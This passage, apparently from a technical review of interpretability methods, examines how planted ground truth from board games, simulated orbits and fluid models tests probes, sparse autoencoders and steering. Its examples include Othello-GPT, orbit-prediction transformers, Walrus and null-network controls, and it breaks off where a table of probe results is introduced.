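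Probing an untrained network of the same design measures how much a probe can extract when the network has learned nothing. This matters for the pendulum because energy is a smooth function of the two inputs. A wide layer with random parameters may already combine the inputs in enough ways for a linear probe to reconstruct the energy. Liao and Cao's controls, shuffled labels and random directions, don't rule this out.

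### Sparse autoencoders with a known set of features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations made by combining 3,200 known features. Three of the four kinds of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth, TopK, which limits every input to the same number of active features, recovered 43%.

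The features in this test occurred independently, which is easier than what real networks are likely to present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) intend their benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, as a minimum test for SAEs. It contains 16,384 features, some of which can appear only when a more general one does. When Korznikov and colleagues ran it with 100 active features per input, TopK again did best. They measured the cosine between each true feature and the closest learned one, where 1 means the same direction. TopK averaged 0.83 and explained 95% of the variance. A design called Matryoshka averaged only 0.38 but still explained 84%.

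Recovery also depends on how the data are scaled. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) planted 16 features in eight dimensions and matched each to one direction learned by the SAE. The average cosine between the features and their matches was 0.91. It fell to 0.51 when they stretched the dimensions unequally, by factors of up to 100, although the data contained the same information. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions matched in the same way would also score about 0.5, so recovery had fallen to around chance. Undoing the stretch restored the score in this case. In another experiment, where the planted features belonged to the stretched space, undoing it made recovery worse, and nobody knows which case applies to a real model.

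Real activations have no list of true features to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines that could learn very little. In one, they set the feature directions at random and froze them. In another, they let the directions move only slightly from their random starting points. In a third, they randomly set and froze the part of the SAE that decides which features are active. The results below are for one kind of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model.

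| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of a probe using one feature | Success at editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Choice of active features fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and the best baseline scored 0.87. A direction that stayed close to random can therefore yield a fluent description that predicts new cases.

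No single baseline tested by Korznikov and colleagues matched the trained SAEs on every score, so their claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is slightly too strong. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But the margins were often small. Someone who saw only the trained SAEs' scores would probably have attributed them entirely to learning. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite similar results, in which SAEs trained on randomised language models scored about as well in several settings as SAEs trained on real ones.

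Planted features can also expose faults in the scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared 35 SAEs trained on the artificial activations with a perfect SAE built from the true features. One popular score, which measures how well deleting features removes a known bias from a probe, ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. When the test deleted 500 features, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Scores from probes that used only a few SAE features tracked true quality much more closely. Even so, when the probes used 16 features, nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single planted features, although the SAEs' learned directions were still far from the true ones. Before relying on a score, a tester should therefore calculate it for both a perfect and a random recovery.

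## Building the test from a board game

The record of a board game lists the moves but not the positions of the pieces. A short program can use the rules to work out those positions after each move without error. A tester can therefore train a network on lists of moves alone, look for the board in its activations, and score the result square by square. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, uses chess for this reason.

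Othello has simpler rules than chess, but it allows far too many games for a network to memorise. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose D4 and E5 start black, and D5 and E4 start white. Black opens at C5, which traps D5 and turns it black. White replies at C4, which traps D4 and turns it white. The record of this game is just "C5, C4". The record omits D4's change of colour, which affects which moves are legal next.

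### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token represented one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The input did not include the rules or the layout of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to C5.

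On new games, the trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games had an error rate of 5.17%.

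They then tested whether the network represented the board, using probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer, which can capture non-linear relationships, got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network but never fewer than 25% on an untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board is "nonlinear in an essential way".

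The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the concern that a more flexible probe may have worked out the board from the moves by itself. The result on the untrained network counts against this, although a random network may pass on the moves less clearly than a trained one.

The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed, and repeated this in each of the later layers. If the network uses the board, it should then predict moves that are legal on the altered board. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 2.68 errors per position without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Each wrong move counts as two errors, so 0.12 is about one wrong move in 17 positions. The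 method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, which can't have appeared in training.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same network and changed the labels. Their probes classified each square as empty, "mine" (a disc of the player about to move) or "yours" (a disc of the opponent). After the moves C5 and C4 it is black's turn, so the white disc on D4 is "yours". If the disc is still white after black moves, it becomes "mine" because it is then white's turn.

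With these labels, linear probes got only 0.4% of squares wrong at the best layer. In the same experiments, the error never fell below 25% when the labels were black and white.

Some arithmetic explains the difference. Let *owner* be +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and let *turn* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

*colour* = *owner* × *turn*,

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add these two quantities but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour even if the activations contain both. A probe with an extra layer can do the multiplication, which made the network's representation look more complicated than it was.

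The new labels also simplified the interventions. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations at every layer:

*h*_new = *h* + *αp*,

where *p* is the direction and *α* sets the size of the change. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier method.

An investigator who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have reported that the network represents little of the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Othello has the same rules for both players, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful for predicting moves than the black and white that people see. It took a second team to find the right labels even though the rules of the game were well known, which is discouraging for attempts to find unknown structures.

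The black-and-white probes were even weaker evidence than they seemed. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) built a baseline that records who placed each disc but never flips any, and doesn't use the network. It got 80% of squares right, while a linear probe for black and white on Othello-GPT got 74%, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. When the labels were mine and yours instead, the baseline got 81% right and the linear probe 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Garg trained these probes on fewer positions than the original studies did, so their scores are probably a little low.

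### Scoring sparse autoencoders

Board games can also provide an answer key for SAEs, which find features without labels. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs each on Othello-GPT and a chess network. The chess network had learned from 16 million human games and predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time. The answer key listed 768 properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), such as "there is a knight on f3", and 128 for Othello.

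Their first score, coverage, measures how well a single feature matches each property. It uses the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is how often the property is present when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the property is present. Coverage takes the F1 of the best feature for each property and averages over the properties.

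Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions. One feature is active in the 50 that have a pawn on e4, and a second feature is active in the other 50. Neither is active in any other position. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so the coverage for this property is only 0.67.

The second score, board reconstruction, can combine several features to detect one property. It counts a property as present whenever any feature with a precision of at least 95% for that property is active. In the example, the two features together detect the knight in all 100 positions with no false positives. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to select the high-precision features and another 1,000 to calculate the F1 of the reconstructed boards. The best results were as follows.

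| Score | SAE on an untrained network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

SAEs on untrained networks scored much lower, so the SAEs clearly recovered something the networks had learned. But they missed some of what the probes found, and individual features rarely matched one piece on one square. An appendix to the paper lists lower scores for chess, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

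The scores depended heavily on which pieces were counted. Early in a chess game most pieces are still on their starting squares, so much of the board can be predicted from the move number alone. Karvonen and colleagues tested an SAE on the chess network's first layer, which holds very little information about the board. The SAE scored 0.52 for reconstruction when they counted pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when they didn't.

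SAEs did much worse on ideas from chess strategy. For forks, in which one piece attacks several others, the best coverage was 0.38 and the best reconstruction 0.13. Even a linear probe reached an F1 of only 0.68, so the network may not represent forks linearly, or at all. The researchers also chose the list of properties, so a feature that tracked something they hadn't thought of received no credit.

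### Many local rules

Finding the board in a network doesn't show how the network computes it. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are probably "theirs". The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and later layers then correct the error.

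Other rules detect legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. For 75% of them, Lin and colleagues found a neuron (a single unit of the network) in layers 4 to 6 that was active almost exactly when a pattern for that move was present. Disabling such a neuron usually changed the move's probability only slightly, as expected if many rules contribute to the prediction. Some neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game.

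Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network has only a collection of such rules, though they can't exclude a compact algorithm alongside it. Commenters on the post doubted that a tidier solution was possible. Working out the board one move at a time takes up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to do many checks in parallel. Even a neat program looks like a long series of local checks when a computer runs it.

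These findings are compatible with the interventions, because the rules are a way of calculating the board. But they suggest that the network hasn't learned Othello the way a person would explain it. Someone who read the network neuron by neuron might find a thousand special cases, and would still have to notice that one sentence about trapping discs covers them all.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted each neuron with a decision tree of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then disabled the neurons that the trees linked to a particular pattern that makes a move legal. The probability the network gave the move fell about twice as much when that pattern made it legal as when a different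 pattern did. It seldom fell close to zero, so the network must have other ways of recognising the same move.

Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it computed the correct board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough to find them. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board and a simpler method.

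### Whether the board result holds up

The original result has held through several changes to the experiment. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) lists *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) as a replication across network designs. Chawla, Hall and Lovato also trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant only the outermost two trapped discs flip, and in another the trapped discs disappear. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in a variant nearly as well as probes trained on the variant itself.

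They also scrambled the names of the squares while keeping the rules. The probe directions for the two versions then looked unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03, but rotating one set to fit the other raised the average to 0.98. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same kind of rotation, so the rotation accounts for only some of the agreement.

Results are less reassuring for networks trained on games between skilled players. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and others on an Othello network trained on championship games. The network could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

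Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 chess networks against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Every network made illegal moves against it. One network, trained on ten million random games, predicted legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary tests but made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this opponent.

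Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that in most of these networks the board a probe decodes plays no causal role in the choice of move. When an opponent tried to confuse the probe and the network made an illegal move, that move was usually illegal on the decoded board too, so the network chose wrongly even though the probe had decoded the position correctly. This is good evidence that an accurate internal board doesn't guarantee legal moves, but weaker evidence that the networks don't use the board. The probes read only the last layer and labelled pieces by colour, a choice that had already misled researchers on Othello, and nobody edited the decoded board to see whether the moves changed.

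Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves in Othello-GPT without labels by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Their measure ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. When they applied it to SAE features, the best of eight kinds of SAE reached 75%, though picking the best of eight probably inflated that figure somewhat.

### Rules that everybody knows

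In all of these studies, the researchers already knew the game. They looked for a board because they knew there was one, and they could tell when a probe was failing because they could compute the right answer. An AI agent investigating the network would also know chess and Othello, and has probably read about Othello-GPT. It would help to change the rules. A tester could train a network on a variant like those in *MetaOthello* and keep the change secret. Chawla and colleagues did not run such a test because they were studying how one network handles several games and needed the rules to train their probes.

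A network could also track things other than the board. Othello-GPT represents which discs the last move flipped, and some of its neurons track the move number. It is trained only to predict legal moves, and some evidence suggests that Othello networks group together boards that allow the same legal moves. The board itself can also be described in more than one way. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) point out in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that using a separate probe for every square ignores the distinction between squares and colours. If the answer key contains only the board, an investigator who correctly reports one of these other quantities will fail the test. The tester can reduce this risk by listing beforehand everything else that a program could compute from the moves and checking the report against that list too.

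## Building the test from simulated physics

Simulated physics gives the tester an exact law and as much data as the network needs. It also comes closer to scientific discovery than a board game does, because a good theory of motion answers questions beyond the one that prompted it. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

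*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law covers comets, tides and falling stones. A tester can therefore train a network to predict orbits and ask whether it has learned the force as well.

### A network trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They recorded the positions at regular intervals and turned every coordinate into one of 7,000 tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion of these tokens to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

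The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. To see what law its predictions followed, they fine-tuned it again on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression.

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. A program combines variables, constants and operations such as addition and division at random, keeps the formulas that fit best, and varies them further. Longer formulas nearly always fit a little better, so the program also needs a rule for when to stop adding terms. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, compare each formula with the next simpler one and choose the formula with the highest value of

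score = −Δ log(error) / Δ complexity.

Suppose *m*₁*m*₂/*r* has a complexity of 5 and an error of 0.4, *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² has a complexity of 7 and an error of 0.001, and a formula with an extra term has a complexity of 12 and an error of 0.0009. Moving from the first formula to the second scores log(400)/2, or about 3, while moving from the second to the third scores only about 0.02. The program therefore reports the second formula, the inverse-square law.

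Vafa and colleagues ran such a search on five random samples of the network's force predictions and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. For comparison, they built an "oracle", a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the forces from the most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

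The network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but Vafa and colleagues go further than their experiment allows when they conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, whose predictions follow a single fixed function. More likely, no short formula fits this function, and the search returned a different formula for each sample.

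The test also requires information that the orbits may not contain. The path of a light planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the strength of the force on it can't be worked out from its positions. The researchers partly compensated by including the force at two moments from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again returned a wrong formula, *F* ∝ *m*₁/exp(*r*). In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest force on each planet was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. The missing mass therefore can't explain the whole failure.

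### Testing how a network extrapolates

A few examples always fit many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of those rules to others. Someone who knows Newton's laws will extrapolate from a few measurements in a way that depends on masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues' main method, the inductive bias probe, checks whether a network's extrapolations are consistent with a given theory. The probe treats the network as a black box that can be trained further and, despite its name, doesn't read activations.

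The simplest version applies when the system has a finite number of states. For example, if the frog starts on the first lily pad in its row, the calls "right" and "right, right, left" both leave it on the second pad, so they lead to the same state.

1. The tester gives every pad a random label, 0 or 1.
2. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 sequences of calls, each paired with the label of the pad where it ends.
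3. The copy predicts the labels of other sequences.
4. The tester repeats this with 100 different labellings, starting from the original network each time, and counts how often the predictions for two sequences agree.

The first measure is the inductive bias towards respecting state,

R-IB = P(predictions agree | same state),

and the second is the inductive bias towards distinguishing state,

D-IB = 1 − P(predictions agree | different states).

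A network that always answered 1 would score perfectly on R-IB and zero on D-IB, so the tester needs both. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

They applied the probe to five kinds of network trained on the lily-pad puzzle and on Othello, three of which are shown below. The LSTM and Mamba-2 read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary, which suits the puzzle. "From scratch" means the network had random parameters before it saw the 100 labelled examples.

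| Network | Five pads: R-IB | Five pads: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from scratch | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, from scratch | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, from scratch | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

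All the pretrained networks chose legal moves at least 99% of the time. But pretraining did not raise the transformer's R-IB on Othello, and it lowered its D-IB. The pretrained networks tended to give the same label to different boards.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. They compared pairs of different boards that allow the same moves with pairs that don't. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for the first group and 0.63 for the second, and the other networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right moves.

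This can be consistent with the board probes on Othello-GPT, which read nearly every square correctly, because a network can represent the whole board without relying on it when it learns a new task from 100 examples. The Othello scores also come only from openings of up to ten moves.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the networks had learned more about the board than the new measures show. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% on the task of saying which colour has more discs. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on such tasks, with correlations of up to 0.97, but they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculating from the published scores gives a correlation of −0.96 between the combined score and accuracy on one task, which compares the discs along the edges. Networks with better combined scores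 therefore did worse on that task, though one untrained network with an extreme score largely accounts for the correlation. The claim that the probe predicts performance on new tasks has little support.

Planets don't have a finite list of states, so the orbit test used a more general version. The researchers created 100 small data sets, each with a different target that depended linearly on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on each and measured how similar its predictions were for two inputs *x* and *x*′:

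similarity(*x*, *x*′) = −average over data sets of (*prediction*(*x*) − *prediction*(*x*′))².

They calculated the same quantity for an oracle that received the true state. If the network extrapolated from the Newtonian state, the two similarities would match, and plotting one against the other would give a 45-degree line. The actual line was far from 45 degrees. The network made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

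This method doesn't depend on how the network represents the state, so it doesn't matter whether the network encodes pieces as black and white or as mine and yours. But the tester has to supply the theory, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They would like future methods to construct the network's implicit theory automatically.

### Kepler instead of Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure and made three changes to the training.

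The first was to replace tokens with continuous coordinates. When every coordinate is a token, the network starts with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and has to learn this from data. Liu and colleagues examined the orbit network that Vafa's group had released and found that a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token representations with an *R*² of only 0.86. A circular orbit turned into a fuzzy cloud, which would make it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces. In small experiments on sine waves, the quality of the learned map followed

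1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *D*^(−1.15) *V*^(1.33),

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *V* is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins thus takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

Using continuous coordinates lets small errors build up when the network feeds its own predictions back in, so the simulated planet may fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. The second change, adding random noise to the past positions during training, taught the network to correct these errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every data set size tested.

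Even then the network did not learn Newton's force. The third change was to shorten the context, meaning the number of past positions the network can use. Newton's laws need only two. If *a* is the acceleration and Δ*t* a short time step, then

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a* Δ*t*².

A planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration towards the sun is also 1, with a time step of 0.2. It was at (0.98, −0.20) and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.02, 0.20). Gravity shifts it by (−0.04, 0) to (0.98, 0.20), which is on the circle. A network given only two positions has to compute this shift, whereas a network given 100 can fit an ellipse through them and continue along the curve.

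Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and fitted linear probes for Newtonian and Keplerian quantities. The Newtonian quantity was the force, and the Keplerian quantities were the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector that gives its orientation and how elongated it is.

| Past positions available | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
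| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with long contexts also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy therefore favours Kepler's description over Newton's when both are available.

These results come from probes, so they have the weaknesses described earlier. The force should be easy to read, because every simulated sun has the same mass and the force depends only on the planet's position. The comparison between the two networks is more informative than either score, since both receive the current position but the force can be read almost perfectly from only one of them. Liu and colleagues also found the ellipses in networks they had trained themselves on simpler data. The original orbit network plausibly fits ellipses too, but they did not show this.

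As with the Clock and the Pizza, an investigator who correctly reported the ellipse would have failed if the answer key had contained only Newton's law. Here, though, the two answers are different theories of the world, and Newton's law covers far more than orbits. A fair grader would accept either theory and record which one the investigator found.

The probes found the ellipses only because someone knew from Kepler to look for them. Liu and colleagues admit that "probing requires us to know what to look for a priori". They suggest that a fully automatic system would also need a component such as symbolic regression to search the activations for simple relationships.

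Physicists would also think of energy, but the pendulum experiments showed that a network can encode it without using it. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result in the language model Qwen3-14B, which forecast the motion of masses on springs from numbers in its prompt. Activations that correlated with energy tended to have more influence on successful forecasts, as estimated from gradients.

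### Networks with a place for the law

Researchers had recovered physical laws from networks years before, but from networks whose design already included part of the answer.

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes SciNet, a neural network that compresses observations into a few numbers and makes predictions from them. In one test it received simulated angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards in the sky, but the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun increase steadily. SciNet stored combinations of these Sun-centred angles. Its designers had required the stored numbers to change in a very simple way over time, which favours this choice. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a later system that instead learns how the stored numbers change,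 and it also found that they change at a constant speed.

Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, which treats particles as points joined by connections. For each pair of particles, one part of the network calculates a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that each particle receives, and another part calculates the particle's acceleration from the sum. This closely matches Newtonian mechanics, with messages in place of forces.

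Whether the researchers could read the forces depended on the size of the messages. With 100 numbers per message, the most variable numbers had almost no linear relation to the true forces (*R*² between 0.00 and 0.04). When each message had only as many numbers as the simulation had dimensions, *R*² was between 0.95 and 1.00. A penalty that pushed unneeded numbers towards zero worked about as well for gravity and springs but failed for charged particles (*R*² below 0.01). The researchers looked at only two or three of the 100 numbers in the large messages, so the forces may still have been present, spread over the rest.

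Applied to the compact messages, symbolic regression returned formulas such as

(0.021 Δ*x* − 0.077 Δ*y*) *m*₂ / *r*³

for an inverse-square force. Here Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the distances between the particles along two axes. Dividing them by *r* gives a direction, which leaves 1/*r*² for the strength. Splitting the network into parts also makes the search feasible. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together means trying 10¹⁸ combinations, whereas searching for them separately means trying two billion.

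In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the approach to the motion of the sun, planets and large moons over 30 years and recovered a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues point out that this network, unlike their own transformer, had Newton's laws of motion built in.

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem whose correct formula was unknown, predicting how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter in a simulated universe. The formula they extracted had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one scientists had designed by hand. They repeated the exercise without the clumps in the densest surroundings and obtained a formula of the same form. On the omitted clumps, this formula had an error of 0.089, compared with 0.142 for the network it came from. This is a real case of knowledge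 extraction, and the earlier tests on known forces gave some reason to trust it. But those tests support the method only for networks of this design. In an ordinary transformer, an investigator doesn't know which part, if any, calculates the force.

### A large model of fluids

Walrus is a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that predicts how fluids, gases, plasmas and similar systems change over time. It was trained on simulations of 19 kinds of system, whose equations are known, so there is a ground truth for its task but not for its mechanism.

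Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, looked for directions in Walrus's activations that correspond to physical concepts. They used simulations of shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and may roll up into vortices. They averaged the activations over simulations with vortices, did the same for smooth flow, and took the difference:

*d* = mean(*h* | vortices) − mean(*h* | smooth flow).

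Subtracting this direction from the activations during a prediction made vortices disappear. This alone is weak evidence, because Walrus predicts changes from one moment to the next, so suppressing all change would also leave the flow smooth. The researchers therefore added the direction to a smooth flow, and vortices appeared. They found directions for diffusion and speed in the same way. The diffusion direction blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids, and the speed direction made vortices form earlier or later.

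The direction also affected systems it didn't come from. It increased rotation in a simulation of colliding gases, mostly along shock fronts, where vortices would be expected. In a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid flow, it turned drifting spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of rotation.

The full vortex direction has a separate value for every location in the flow, so adding it might paste in an average picture of a vortex. Consistent with this, subtracting it sometimes inverted the pressure field instead of flattening it. Fear and colleagues then averaged the direction over locations, which removes any such picture. Adding the averaged direction at a higher strength still produced a vortex, but a smaller and less well-formed one. They used this averaged version for the results on gases and chemicals.

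Their evidence is mostly images, with no comparison with random directions, and they leave open whether the steered flows obey the laws of physics. Strong steering visibly distorted the pressure and velocity. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports a similar intervention on a video model, but shows the effect only in the model's internal representations, not in generated video.

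Fear and colleagues knew which concepts they wanted, so they could sort the simulations by concept. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) tried the harder task of finding out what Walrus represents without choosing concepts first. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and got 22,528 features, too many to inspect. They therefore ranked the features by how closely each one's total activity during a simulation followed enstrophy, a measure of how much rotation a flow contains.

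The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. To find out what chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the enstrophy values in time and recalculated the correlations, which gave a threshold of 0.30 at the 99th percentile. About 10% of all features exceeded it, ten times as many as chance would predict. This leaves more than 2,000 candidates without showing which matter.

The threshold is probably also too low. Enstrophy changes gradually during a simulation, as do many other quantities, so any feature that drifts steadily may correlate with it. Shuffling removes this gradual change, which makes the real correlations look more remarkable than they are.

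Maps of where the features were active were inconclusive. Early in the simulations, some features marked the same kind of region in two different flows. Later the patterns broke up or moved unpredictably, and in a third flow even the top features showed no clear pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't tell whether Walrus lacks stable physical concepts or whether their method missed them, because they studied one layer with one sparse autoencoder. They advise caution about any claim that such a model has learned physics. On this evidence, researchers can steer Walrus with a known concept but can't yet extract a new one from it.

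### Null networks and predictions made in advance

A better estimate of chance comes from running the same analysis on networks that can't have learned the structure. Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, did this for physics-informed networks, which are much smaller than Walrus, with five layers of 128 units. Such a network receives a place *x* and a time *t* and outputs a quantity *u*, such as the velocity of a fluid there. Its training penalises any output that violates a given equation. For example, Burgers' equation is

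∂*u*/∂*t* + *u* ∂*u*/∂*x* = *ν* ∂²*u*/∂*x*².

The second term on the left, called advection, describes how the fluid carries itself along. The term on the right, called diffusion, describes how viscosity of strength *ν* smooths the flow.

The researchers trained 36 networks on 12 equations, then used linear probes and sparse autoencoders to look for the equations' individual terms in the activations. They calculated the true values of the terms from independent solutions of the equations. Using the network's own output instead would have guaranteed some agreement, because the output is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations.

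For every equation, they also built a set of "null networks", some untrained and some trained on other equations, and ran the same analysis on them. A result counted only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the null networks' results. The pendulum experiments lacked this control. They rejected shuffling as a control because every smooth quantity they tried easily passed a shuffling test.

Comparison with the null networks ruled out many apparent discoveries. On the heat equation, whose solution is very smooth, probes recovered nearly everything from every network, including the untrained ones. Across the first six equations, a probe beat the null networks for 16 of 25 quantities, and the best sparse autoencoder feature did so for 13.

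Patil and colleagues then tested whether their findings would hold on new equations. Before training any of the new networks, they wrote five predictions, with thresholds and scoring rules, into their analysis code and stored a timestamped record. One prediction was a negative control: the plain size of *u* would not beat the null networks by the required margin. All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 individual checks passed. The table gives the *R*² of the probes. Its last column is from a further check that tried to reconstruct each term from *x*, *t* and the network's output alone.

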